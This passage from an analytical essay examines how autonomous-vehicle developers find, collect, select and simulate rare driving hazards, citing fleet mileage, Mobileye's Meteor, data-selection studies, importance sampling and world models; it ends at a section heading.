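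Tesla's unsupervised service grew quickly in the second half of 2026. In July, Tesla reported a total of 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). In August, the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervision (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*), and by 3 September the total had passed one million miles (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Tesla's best week up to late October was 558,000 miles, compared with a weekly average of 3.9 million for Waymo in the spring (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

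On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, says it was not clear whether this included supervised driving. If the total excluded supervised driving, Tesla must have averaged at least 800,000 miles a week since mid-October, well above its best week before then. Kothari cites a crowd-sourced count of more than 1,300 vehicles, some of them Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals.

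The Cybercabs had eight crashes in their first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026), but that number is hard to interpret without their mileage and the causes of the crashes. Tesla has said it may deliver Cybercabs to private buyers by the end of 2026, though *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) points out that the buyers would not be able to use them.

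Tesla's unsupervised service began before the fleet reached 10 billion supervised miles and grew quickly afterwards. This timing only weakly supports Musk's estimate, because driving in a few chosen cities is a much smaller task than driving anywhere a customer might go. If Waymo's 271 million miles are too few to judge the worst outcomes, 10 million miles provide almost no evidence about them.

### How many examples a fleet can collect

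Suppose a driver encounters a fallen motorcyclist in the lane once every 10 million miles. A fleet that drives 200 million miles a year, about Waymo's pace in autumn 2026, would encounter this 20 times a year. One that drives 5 billion miles would encounter it 500 times. The table also includes Tesla's supervised fleet, at 29 million miles a day. Its figures assume, for illustration, that the triggers catch one in ten of these events and raise one false alarm every 10,000 miles.

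| Miles driven a year | Events met a year | Events uploaded | False alarms uploaded | Years to meet the event 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 20 | 2 | 20,000 | 50 |
| 5 billion | 500 | 50 | 500,000 | 2 |
| 10.6 billion | 1,060 | 106 | 1.06 million | 0.9 |

The larger fleets have an advantage here because 20 examples cannot cover many combinations of weather, light and road. But their advantage is a fixed factor, so for an event 25 times rarer, the fleet that drives 5 billion miles gets only 20 examples a year.

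The false alarms matter as much as the fleet's size. In the second row, only one upload in 10,000 shows the motorcyclist. At 30 seconds per clip, a person would need more than 4,000 hours to find 50 examples. Better triggers would reduce that time, and so would software that screened the clips first.

Very heavy tails cause a different problem, which is that few kinds of surprise are seen twice. In Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds of surprise, each kind appears once in 100 billion miles. At Tesla's pace, a fleet would meet about 10,000 of those kinds in a year, but only about 500 of them more than once. It would have hardly any second examples to study unless someone could recognise that different surprises belonged together.

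### How Meteor groups failures

Mobileye has built an AI agent called Meteor to do that grouping. Meteor works with millions of hours of driving from many countries, and more than 8 million vehicles send the company new data every day, according to Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026).

Before Meteor can search these recordings, a vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text, must index them. Mobileye explains in its more technical post that the model describes each clip in about 120 words, scores the clip for qualities such as visibility and rarity, and sorts it by weather, road type and time of day. The index also stores a numerical summary of each clip, frame and object, so that software can find others that look similar. Waymo did something comparable on a smaller scale when it used Gemini to search for rare objects for *WOD-E2E* (2025), a dataset of difficult driving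 scenes.

Mobileye's worked example starts with a network that overlooks a pedestrian.

1. Meteor examines the failure and proposes a cause. Here it suggests that the network expects to see a head, a torso and legs together, and so gives too little weight to people who are partly hidden.
2. It writes search queries for other scenes that should cause the same failure, such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood".
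3. It retrieves the matching scenes and runs the network on them. If the network does significantly worse than its average, Meteor accepts the explanation. If not, the first failure was probably a fluke or a labelling mistake.
4. It passes scenes from the confirmed group to the training process. When the recordings contain too few, a companion tool generates more.

The same steps might lead from missing the road worker's stop sign to a group such as "traffic sign held by a person". That one failure could then bring in examples that the network represented quite differently.

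Mobileye expresses the aim as a mathematical objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which a very rare failure hardly affects. An older method, boosting, concentrates on the individual examples with the worst results, so a single wrong label can mislead it. Mobileye's version looks for the worst group of scenes and averages within that group:

minimise over θ: max over s of E[ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from G(s)

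Here θ stands for the network's weights, s for a named scenario, and G(s) for a source of variations on it. The network f_θ receives a scene x, the correct answer is y, and ℓ measures the error.

For example, suppose a network fails in 0.1% of ordinary scenes and in 90% of scenes with a fallen motorcyclist. Boosting might focus training on an ordinary scene with a wrong label, where the network's correct answer is always counted as a failure. Under Mobileye's objective, training would skip that scene, because the network does well on variations of it, and focus on the scenes with fallen motorcyclists.

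The objective doesn't account for how often a scenario occurs, so a failure that might happen once in a trillion miles can take priority over one that happens every day. The search for the worst scenario can also keep returning to cases that more training may not fix. The cameras can't see through the dust behind Karpathy's truck, so the failure rate there may stay high no matter how many dust clouds the network trains on. A developer would have to limit the list of scenarios or weight them by frequency and harm.

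Mobileye excludes "black swans" from the list, describing them as essentially unrepeatable combinations of rare conditions. How much danger this leaves out depends on how broad the groups are. Meteor could reach most of Koopman's 100,000 surprises through similar cases if they belong to a few hundred groups like "partly hidden person", but nearly all of them are black swans if each is unlike the others.

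Mobileye does not report in either post how much Meteor has reduced any failure rate. It shows what Meteor has found, including an aeroplane on a road and passengers spilling out of a bus, and argues that the tail of rare cases, though huge, can be listed with the right tools. Measurements on scenes kept out of training would test that claim.

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a related study, retrained driving models on their own failures and tested them on recordings from a real vehicle. After retraining, one model planned a path that avoided a collision in 74.0% of cases, up from 55.9%, and slowed down in advance of the danger in 57.6%, up from 22.0%. But in matching scenes without the danger, its rate of unnecessary braking rose to 12.8%, and it made less progress. Collecting failures can therefore make a car too cautious unless the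 training data also include harmless scenes that look similar.

### Chosen examples compared with random ones

Several experiments have tested whether choosing data works better than adding more at random. Zheng and colleagues ran an early one in 2024. They started with a dataset of 2 million recorded demonstrations and picked two rare types of scenario that their model handled poorly. They then added more examples of those types while keeping the total the same.

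For one type, a lane change involving a side road, they increased the number of examples from 4,972 to 21,836, and the error in the predicted path fell by 33%. For the other, joining a main road from a side road, they increased the number from 643 to 2,569, and the error fell by about a quarter.

In their scaling law, error fell with total data to the power −0.188. A 33% reduction from general data alone would therefore take about 8.3 times as much data, or some 15 million more demonstrations, compared with the 17,000 used in the targeted version. This comparison assumes that general data would have reduced error on the rare type as quickly as it reduced average error.

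Returns still diminished within each type. Error scaled as the number of targeted examples to the power −0.27 for the lane change and −0.20 for joining the main road, so it fell not much faster than with general data. Targeting required fewer new examples because the developers were multiplying a small set of one type instead of a large general dataset. For an event as rare as the fallen motorcyclist, even that may be too many to collect. Zheng and colleagues added 1,926 examples of joining a main road. A fleet that met a rarer event 20 times a year would need almost a century to collect that many examples of it.

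Later studies chose data automatically. Liu and colleagues removed samples from a set of one million and trained a small model on what was left. They laid a grid over the road around the car and counted how often the recorded paths passed through each cell. Then they measured how evenly the paths were spread with the formula for entropy:

H = −Σ (N_i/N) log(N_i/N)

N_i is the number of path points in cell i and N is the total. A sample that follows a rare path raises H, while another recording of a car standing still or driving straight tends to lower it. The method keeps the samples that raise H most.

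With 40% of the data removed this way, the model scored 84.5 in simulated driving, about the same as the 84.2 it scored with all the data. With 40% removed at random, it scored 78.0. With half the data removed, it scored 79.1 using this method and 72.8 using random removal. Small differences in these results are probably noise, since the model did better with 40% removed at random than with 30%.

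*Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents MOSAIC, a data selection method that directly accounts for diminishing returns. MOSAIC divides a pool of clips into groups, such as cities. It then trains a few pilot models and uses the curve a(1 − e^(−n/τ)) to estimate how much adding n clips from a group improves the driving score. Here, a is the most that a group can improve the score, and τ sets how quickly the gains shrink as clips are added. MOSAIC then adds clips one at a time, always from the group where the next clip should help most.

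The table shows results for a model that started with 1,000 clips and a score of 72.0. The score combines nine measures, including avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable part of the road.

| Clips added | Chosen at random | Scenes the model was least sure about | Chosen by MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 72.8 | 70.8 | 77.4 |
| 1,000 | 75.8 | 71.1 | 81.7 |
| 4,000 | 80.4 | 73.5 | 84.3 |

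MOSAIC needed over 80% fewer clips than random selection to reach the same score. In a second test, on a dataset that its makers had already filtered for interesting scenes, training on 2,400 clips selected by MOSAIC matched the result of training on all 4,141.

Dimlioglu and colleagues found that choosing the scenes where the model's predictions were least certain worked worse than choosing at random, which is a warning for anyone designing triggers. They measured uncertainty by how widely the model spread its probability over possible paths. This measure may pick out scenes with several good answers, such as the double-parked van that half of all drivers pass and half wait behind, and training on those scenes would improve the model little.

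Good selection gave the model a large early gain, but MOSAIC's returns diminished too. Going from 250 to 1,000 clips added 4.3 points, and going from 1,000 to 4,000 added 2.6. Clips from Boston and Singapore helped most at first, and then clips from Pittsburgh helped most until the pool ran out of them.

These studies give good evidence that most ordinary driving data are redundant, but much less evidence about rare hazards. MOSAIC's largest gain came from keeping the car on the drivable part of the road, which it must do on every trip, and Zheng and colleagues studied manoeuvres that appear hundreds or thousands of times in 2 million demonstrations.

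### The best mix of common and rare cases

Once a developer has a way to find rare cases, it still has to decide how much of the training data they should make up. Novikov answers this for the memorizing model, in which one example is enough to master a situation. Suppose situation k makes up a share p_k of real driving and a share π_k of the training data. After D training examples, the expected share of real driving that the learner can handle is

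L = 1 − Σ p_k(1 − π_k)^D

The developer chooses the π_k to make L as large as possible. With K situations, the best shares are

π_k = 1 − (K − 1) p_k^(−1/(D − 1)) / Σ p_j^(−1/(D − 1))

If the formula gives a rare situation a negative share, the best plan is to leave it out of training and repeat the calculation for the rest. As D grows, the exponent −1/(D − 1) approaches zero, so every power approaches one and every share approaches 1/K. With a large enough budget, all situations should therefore get nearly equal shares, however rare they are on the road.

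Novikov's example has four situations that make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of real driving. The table compares three mixes. The results for the two simple mixes with ten examples come from applying the same formula.

| Training examples | Best shares for the four situations | Driving handled, real frequencies | Driving handled, equal shares | Driving handled, best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5%, 37.5%, 0, 0 | 57.5% | 43.8% | 61.3% |
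| 5 | 42.7%, 34.8%, 22.5%, 0 | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.2% |
| 10 | 33.2%, 29.3%, 23.7%, 13.8% | 93.2% | 94.4% | 96.0% |
| 20 | 28.9%, 27.0%, 24.3%, 19.8% | 97.6% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Of the two simple mixes, copying real frequencies works better with up to eight examples, and equal shares work better with nine or more. With very few examples, the best mix favors common situations even more than copying does and leaves out the rarest ones, because using an example on a 5% case leaves one fewer for a case that makes up half of all driving.

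This advice doesn't account for severity, because the formula weights a wasted second and a fatal crash equally. A developer can correct this by multiplying each p_k by the harm a failure would do. If failing in the 5% situation is ten times as harmful as in the others, that situation should get as much training as the one that makes up 50% of driving, even with a budget of only two examples. At 100 times the harm, it should get about 91% of that budget.

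The model also assumes that every situation takes a developer the same effort to obtain. On the road, finding an ordinary octagon takes almost no effort, while finding the T-shirt takes 100 million miles of searching. Novikov notes that the calculation can include both unequal effort and situations that need several repetitions. If the learner forgets, rare situations need regular practice, and leaving them out is no longer the best plan.

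Repeating the few examples a developer has takes less work than finding new ones, but it adds no variety. *FlowDrive* (2025) estimates that a million samples from nuPlan, a widely used driving dataset, might include 350,000 of a car standing still and only one of a certain type of lane change. One of the paper's methods weights each type of scenario by roughly the inverse of its frequency. If the weights were exactly inverse to frequency, the model would train on that one lane change as often as on all the standing-still samples combined, with the same cars in the same places every time.

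### What a search misses

Targeted collection can find only events that the fleet has encountered. A company that keeps its cars off freeways will not find freeway closures, however it sets its triggers. A person or a program must also be able to describe what to look for. Liu and colleagues object that hand-written rules work poorly for cases that nobody anticipated. Meteor writes its own queries, but Mobileye defines a reproducible error as a scenario that the agent can name, so a failure that the agent cannot name falls outside its objective.

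Some methods search for unusual driving instead of unusual scenes. *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) describes a score that is high when a human driver did something rare, such as braking hard or swerving. The entropy method of Liu and colleagues also uses only the car's path. Neither would pick out the student's T-shirt, because the correct response is to keep driving normally. That clip would be very useful for training a car that stopped for every octagon, but not one that had learned to ignore people holding stop signs.

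An error that the software and the driver both make may not trigger a report. Drivers in Austin illegally pass stopped school buses thousands of times a year. If a customer does this and the software in shadow mode would have done the same, there is no disagreement to detect.

Software can also drive correctly for the wrong reason. Jeon and colleagues removed other vehicles at random from simulated scenes, which should have made driving easier, but their models drove worse. They conclude that the models partly relied on surrounding traffic in ways irrelevant to the task. When the usual traffic is present, the car's path looks fine, so a trigger that compares paths doesn't detect the problem.

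A developer can look for such blind spots by having people review driving that set off no triggers, but this works only for fairly common errors. To be 95% confident that an unnoticed error happens less than once in 10 million miles, reviewers would have to watch about 30 million miles without seeing it, which is a million hours of video at 30 miles an hour. Staging a known hazard, such as a road worker with a hand-held sign, takes much less work and shows whether a trigger fires, but only for hazards that someone has already thought of.

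## Simulating rare events

A developer who needs a thousand examples of fallen motorcyclists can simulate them, as Mobileye's Meteor does when there are too few recordings. But a developer who simulates ordinary traffic and waits for something to go wrong will still wait a long time, because rare events are also rare in that simulation.

Suppose a car crashes on one simulated trip in a million. The number of crashes in a test varies by chance, typically by about its square root, so a developer needs about 100 crashes to estimate the crash rate to within 10%. That takes 100 million trips. If engineers make the car ten times safer, an equally precise estimate takes a billion trips.

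Henry Liu and Shuo Feng call this the curse of rarity. In the 2022 version of *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, they show that it affects training as well as testing. As in Mobileye's argument, common scenes add noise to what a network learns from rare ones. If only one scene in a million carries a useful correction, the variance of the average correction is, under simplifying assumptions, at least a million times what it would be if only the rare scenes contributed.

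This variance is about ten times as large for an event ten times as rare. The 2024 version calls this growth "exponential" because it measures rarity by the number of zeros in the probability.

Liu and Feng also argue that it is not essential whether dangerous events have a long tail. That is right for measuring a crash rate, because a single kind of crash with a probability of one in a million takes as many random trips to measure as 1,000 kinds whose probabilities add up to one in a million. But the shape of the tail determines how many kinds of failure engineers have to find and fix.

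### Importance sampling

Statisticians avoid most of the waiting for rare events with a standard method called importance sampling. They make the dangerous events more frequent in the simulation, then correct the result by giving each one less weight.

1. On real roads, another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the tested car crashes in one in 100 of those cases. Its crash rate is therefore one in a million trips.
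2. The simulator stages the cut-in on half of all trips, which is 5,000 times its natural frequency.
3. In 20,000 simulated trips, about 10,000 include a cut-in and about 100 end in a crash.
4. Each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. The weighted total is 0.02 crashes in 20,000 trips, or one in a million.

The estimate rests on 100 crashes, so it is about as precise as before, but it took 20,000 trips instead of 100 million. In general, if trip x has probability P(x) on real roads and q(x) in the simulator, the estimate from n trips is

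crash rate ≈ (1/n) Σ crash(x) × P(x)/q(x)

where crash(x) is one if the trip ends in a crash and zero otherwise. The result is correct on average as long as the simulator can produce every trip that could end in a crash.

An estimate that is correct on average can still be wrong in most individual tests. Suppose the car also has an unknown fault that causes a crash on one in a million trips without any cut-in, so its true crash rate is two in a million. The test includes only about 10,000 trips without a cut-in, so there is a 99% chance that the fault never appears and the estimate stays at one in a million. In the remaining 1% of cases, a single crash raises the estimate to about 100 in a million. Over many tests, the estimates would average out to the true rate, but a developer who runs the test once will almost certainly get half the true rate.

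Importance sampling is also difficult for long trips in heavy traffic, because the weight of a trip is the product of the weights of all the decisions that other drivers make during it. If each altered decision multiplied the average squared weight by 1.1, a hundred of them would multiply it by nearly 14,000, and a few trips with huge weights would dominate the result. Liu and Feng give this as the reason most early uses of importance sampling covered only simple scenes.

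An alternative called importance splitting breaks a rare event into more likely stages. The simulator copies each trip that reaches a dangerous intermediate stage, such as following too closely, and lets the copies continue independently. An event with a probability of one in a million might become six stages, each with a probability of one in ten. Choosing the stages is the difficult part, because it requires knowing what usually comes before the crash.

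### Dense reinforcement learning

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues made importance sampling work in much more complex traffic. They used reinforcement learning to train a network to decide when a simulated driver should do something dangerous and what the driver should do. Reinforcement learning normally works poorly here because a trip consists of many steps of a tenth of a second, and hardly any of them affect whether the trip ends in a crash.

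Their solution was to train the network only on the critical steps. To find these, they calculated a cautious upper estimate of the chance of a crash within the next second or so of each step. They then removed the other steps and joined the critical ones together. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre, describes this as removing the long spans in which everyone behaves as expected.

In a preliminary experiment, the network controlled the eight cars nearest to the tested one and received a reward only when it caused a crash. The method removed 99.3% of the steps from the training data, including every step of 80.5% of the trips. The network learned to cause crashes from the remaining data, while one trained on all the data made no progress. In one crash, a car cut in and forced the tested car to brake, which let another car move across 2.8 seconds later. Deleting the 28 uneventful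 steps between the two manoeuvres made them adjacent in the training data.

A simulation meant to measure the crash rate has to alter traffic less than one meant to cause as many crashes as possible. To measure the rate, the network controlled only the probability that the most dangerous nearby car would make a hostile move. Every other car kept its natural behaviour, so its decisions had a weight of one and did not make the product of the weights unstable. The network was rewarded during training for traffic that made the estimated crash rate less variable.

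The table gives the number of trials needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m per trial | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km per trial | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
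| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the two-lane highway, the trained traffic raised the crash rate about 20,000-fold, from 1.58 per ten million trials to 3.21 per thousand. The speed-up was only a tenth as large because the crashes had unequal weights. With equal weights, about 9,400 trials would have been enough.

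The figure of 100,000 times comes from the track tests. A Lincoln sedan running Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove on empty tracks while a computer fed it simulated traffic, which the car responded to as if it were real. Nobody could drive 25 million trials on a track, so the figure is based on a comparison with a calculated number.

The urban test was also unlikely to expose a fault unrelated to the staged manoeuvres, like the unknown fault in the example above, because it had only 117 trials. Feng and colleagues cite a scheme that divides a driving scene into six layers, but they mainly varied two, the moving objects and the shape of the road. Weather, signs and temporary changes to the road belong to other layers, so this traffic would never have included the road worker's hand-held stop sign.

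### From research models to commercial trucks

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds the method into a proposed two-part safety test that an independent body could run without access to the car's software. The first part presents set situations, such as another car cutting in, much like a driving test. The second puts the car in adversarial traffic to measure its crash rate and look for failures that nobody predicted. *TeraSim* (2025), a simulator built on the same type of traffic, can produce chains of unlikely events, and the failures it finds depend on how the particular car responds.

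Liu, Wang and colleagues also question the emphasis on rare situations, citing a study in which over 90% of self-driving crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. That is a good reason to test ordinary driving thoroughly, but it does not show that unusual conditions are safe. If 1% of driving took place in unusual conditions and was ten times as dangerous per mile, about 91% of crashes would still happen in ordinary conditions.

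Until recently, researchers had shown these searches working mostly on simple driving software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests two of them on software from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics. In the simulation, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck while errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. By the usual rule of thumb, that shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.15%.

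After 1,000 training runs, each search was run 300 more times. The search that uses reinforcement learning caused collisions in 94.6% of these runs, but nearly all followed a single pattern and depended on extremely unlikely sensor errors. The search that uses a generative model caused collisions in only nine runs, but these were more varied and needed less extreme errors. Braking could not have prevented four of the nine, and the other five resulted from faults in the truck's planning.

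A developer looking for new kinds of failure might therefore prefer the nine collisions to the 284 from the first search, though all of them came from one type of error in one manoeuvre. More broadly, *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) notes that search methods often scale poorly to scenes with many road users, while rare-event methods often rely on simplified traffic models.

### The Waymo World Model

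To test whether a car would recognise a person in a costume, a simulator has to produce what the car's sensors would detect, not just the positions and speeds of traffic. Recent simulators do this with a world model, a neural network that generates what would happen next after a given action, usually as video.

Waymo introduced its World Model in February 2026 (Waymo, 2026). Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos, and trained it further to produce matching camera images and lidar data (distance measurements made with laser pulses). Because of the earlier training on general video, the model can depict things that Waymo's fleet has never recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way.

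Engineers can control a scene in the World Model by changing what the Waymo car does, rearranging the road and its users, or describing the scene in words. Changing the car's actions lets them return to a recorded drive and test whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. Simulators that only reconstruct a recording tend to break down visually when the new route differs too much from the original. The World Model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo's sensors would have detected there.

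Waymo uses these scenes to test the car and prepare it for rare situations before it meets them on the road. In a later post on lessons from driving, Waymo explains that other road users in a simulation have to react to the car, because traffic in a replay is "completely indifferent to your actions". If the car brakes early in a replay, the vehicle behind carries on exactly as recorded. Waymo also says that reactive traffic makes it possible to train the car by reinforcement learning.

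The announcement shows what the model can generate but gives no figures for how much the model has reduced any kind of failure. One of its scenes is a flooded residential street with floating furniture. About ten weeks after the announcement, a Waymo in San Antonio drove into a flooded road. Waymo may have used that scene only as a demonstration, but being able to simulate a hazard does not mean the car can handle it.

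### How much synthetic data helped in OpenLongTail

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLongTail*, measured the effect of synthetic training data on driving. Many videos of rare events come from a single front camera, but driving models often need several views. OpenLongTail estimates how the camera moved and generates the missing side and rear views. The events are real, so the method makes more recordings of rare events usable but doesn't create new kinds of event.

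The researchers retrained Alpamayo R1, an existing driving model, and tested it in closed-loop simulation on 53 rare events. The table shows its driving scores (higher is better).

| Additional training data | Complex intersections | Cyclists | Uncommon vehicles | Work zones | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.457 | 0.534 | 0.575 | 0.683 | 0.534 |
| Random clips only | 0.659 | 0.670 | 0.733 | 0.936 | 0.716 |
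| With real views of rare events | 0.743 | 0.688 | 0.758 | 0.938 | 0.764 |
| With synthetic views of rare events | 0.747 | 0.662 | 0.717 | 0.935 | 0.748 |
| With synthetic views, plus more made from Waymo videos | 0.699 | 0.689 | 0.765 | 0.950 | 0.748 |

Synthetic views did almost as well as real ones on average, which is useful for anyone who has only dashcam footage. But random clips alone produced 85% of the improvement from 0.534 to 0.748, and the rest came from complex intersections. For cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones, the score was slightly worse with synthetic views added than with random clips.

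Adding the Waymo videos improved performance in those three categories but worsened it at complex intersections, so the average stayed the same. The researchers attribute the decline to Waymo's data having too few intersections where people direct traffic or cones mark the route. More rare data therefore helped only when they resembled the test situations.

The average collision rate was 11.1% with random clips, zero with either real or synthetic views, and 5.6% when the Waymo videos were added. These percentages appear to be counts out of 18, so the differences would be one or two collisions.

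### Events that nobody imagined

Koopman objects that simulation tests only what someone has thought of. This applies fully to hand-written scenes. It applies less to adversarial traffic, because a search can combine ordinary manoeuvres in ways no engineer planned, as in the crash with two lane changes 2.8 seconds apart. However, the search can combine only what the simulator models, so if traffic is modelled only as positions and speeds, the search will never produce a student in a stop-sign T-shirt.

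A world model could generate the T-shirt, but only if a person or program asks for it. Dashcam footage from other people's cars can get around this, because it captures whatever happens in front of the camera. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) turned dashcam videos of roadworks into 4,244 simulated scenes from 17 American cities.

They then tested several driving programs on 2,201 of these scenes. Three programs trained on a million ordinary scenarios scored between 18 and 33 out of 100 when other traffic followed its recorded paths. One with hand-written rules scored 53, and one that combined learning with rules scored 57.5. All of them had trouble making the lane changes that temporary layouts required, so the videos revealed a weakness that training on ordinary data had not fixed.

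Even this collection has gaps. The researchers chose the 2,201 scenes automatically, keeping those where a replay of the human driver's route scored at least 90 in the simulator. This check relies on the drivers in the videos having got through without causing an incident. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that it may also reject usable scenes, because the simulator scores conservatively. Real fleet recordings of difficult situations score only 85 when replayed the same way.

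### Generated scenes that end too safely

A simulator that learns from recordings may also make rare events rarer. Suppose a generator perfectly reproduces every frequency in its training data, including that of a situation that occurs once in a million scenes. A new set of a million generated scenes has a 37% chance of leaving that situation out. If it is left out and developers train the next generator only on the new set, the situation is permanently lost.

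Real generators can do worse than this because they learn what usually happens. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested two world models, Vista and GEM, on dashcam images from 100 real accidents. Each model received one image and the path of the car carrying the camera, and had to generate what happened next. When the image came from half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9% of cases and GEM in 12%.

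The other generated videos showed no crash. Sometimes the car slowed down despite its instructions, or the gap to the vehicle ahead stopped closing. In one case, a van crossing the road vanished. The researchers call this survivorship bias, because dangerous moments in ordinary driving data nearly always end safely.

To fix this, they trained a model on roughly equal amounts of ordinary driving and footage from an accident collection, with extra emphasis on the parts of the image that contain other road users. The new model generated the collision in 86% of cases. It also generated collisions in 8% of 50 uneventful clips from the same collection, compared with 2% for the older models. It did so in no more than 1% of clips from ordinary driving data.

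The researchers then used the models to choose between braking and driving on as a pedestrian dummy crossed in front of a real van. Once the dummy had entered the van's path, Vista's predictions led to the correct choice, braking, in 30% of the moments tested, and the new model's predictions led to it in all of them. Before the dummy started to cross, the new model's predictions led to unnecessary braking in three of 30 moments.

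This is good evidence that accident footage corrects the bias, at least for accidents like those in the footage. But the model is still unsuitable for estimating crash rates. If one moment in 10,000 led to a crash, a false-collision rate of 8% would produce more than 900 false predictions for every crash correctly predicted. Adding accident footage also doesn't help with kinds of accident that nobody has filmed.

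### Realism where real examples are fewest

Developers can compare simulated lane-keeping with millions of real examples, but they may have only a handful of examples of a rare crash. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* shows that a simulator can be very inaccurate about rare behavior even when it fits everyday driving. Many simulators assume that drivers' deviations from their expected acceleration follow a bell curve, but in the study's data, deviations of more than five standard deviations occurred, on average, over 70,000 times as often as a bell curve predicts.

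When the researchers simulated human drivers with the bell curve, there were no crashes in 35.3 million miles. Real drivers have about two per million miles, so there should have been about 70. The researchers then replaced the bell curve with a heavy-tailed formula:

δ = (1 + |σ|/a)^(1/k)

Here δ is the chance of a deviation larger than σ, a sets the scale, and k is a negative number that determines how heavy the tail is. This version produced 3.1 crashes per million miles for human drivers (the real rate is about 2) and 1.3 for automated ones (the real rate is about 0.6 to 1.0).

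The study found no statistically significant difference between these rates and the real ones, but this is a weak test. Calculations from the published statistics suggest that the simulated rates are based on about four crashes for human drivers and eight for automated ones. Four crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one to eight per million miles. The study provides strong evidence against the bell curve but only tentative evidence that its replacement is accurate.

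Simulators can also produce too many crashes. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) examined SMART, a learned simulator with the top realism score on a Waymo benchmark. At one large intersection, SMART's left-turning cars failed to yield to oncoming traffic and several collided. A simulator can therefore score well on average and still get dangerous interactions wrong.

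One approach is to check simulators against near misses, which are much more common than crashes. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) was based on the hypothesis that learned simulators would reproduce near misses well enough to predict how often real crashes occur. The simulated crashes themselves were not expected to be reliable predictors, because even the largest driving datasets contain hardly any crashes.

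Another response is to base simulations on records of real crashes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which simulates how a driver forms an intention, notices the danger and reacts before impact. The researchers compared its reaction times and braking with those in real crashes, and report that it matched them more closely than competing methods did. This approach can make the simulated human drivers around a robotaxi more realistic, but developers can learn little from human crashes about mistakes that only a robotaxi would make.

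### How much of the slowdown simulation removes

Simulation is most useful when developers know about a hazard but have too few examples of it. If a fleet encounters a fallen motorcyclist 20 times a year, developers can use recordings of those encounters to generate thousands of variations in lighting, position and traffic. They still need to check the variations against real cases, but they no longer have to wait decades for enough examples.

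Simulation helps much less with hazards that are missing from the simulator. Suppose that, in Koopman's example with 100,000 equally rare kinds of surprise, simulation reproduces some well enough for engineers to fix them before the car reaches the road. The table shows what remains.

| Share of kinds fixed through simulation | Kinds left | Miles between surprises | Kinds found in the next billion miles of driving |
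|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 1 million | about 1,000 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 10 million | about 100 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 100 million | about 10 |

If simulation eliminates 99% of the kinds of unsafe surprise, the car has only one such surprise per 100 million miles, the level Koopman uses as a target, before it has driven a mile on the road. Simulation can greatly reduce the risk, but each remaining kind is as rare as before, so a billion miles of driving still reveals only about 1% of them.

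How much simulation can help a developer therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from kinds of event that the simulator can produce. Developers could test this by choosing a kind of failure that the fleet has already met, removing every example of it from the simulator's training data, and asking engineers who don't know what it is to search for failures. If the engineers regularly found such failures anyway, simulation would be finding some of the unknown kinds as well. This test would be fairer than checking whether simulation had predicted each new failure on the road. That check would make simulation look worse than it is, because the failures that it predicted and engineers fixed no longer occur there.

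## Handling cases never seen before

Targeted collection and simulation both prepare a car for a rare case by supplying examples of it. Generalization would make many of those examples unnecessary. If a car's software had learned how stop signs work and what people print on clothes, the car could drive correctly past the student's T-shirt the first time it appeared.

The ability to handle new cases is the strongest reply to the slowdown argument, because nearly all the arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that one lesson covers one kind of situation. Ed Olson of May Mobility told Tech Brew that a car that learns by rote needs hundreds of millions of miles, while one that can reason about how people behave needs far less data. His example of an edge case is a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. He thinks general vision software already handles strange objects fairly well, and that strange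 behaviour is harder.

### Two ways a lesson can spread

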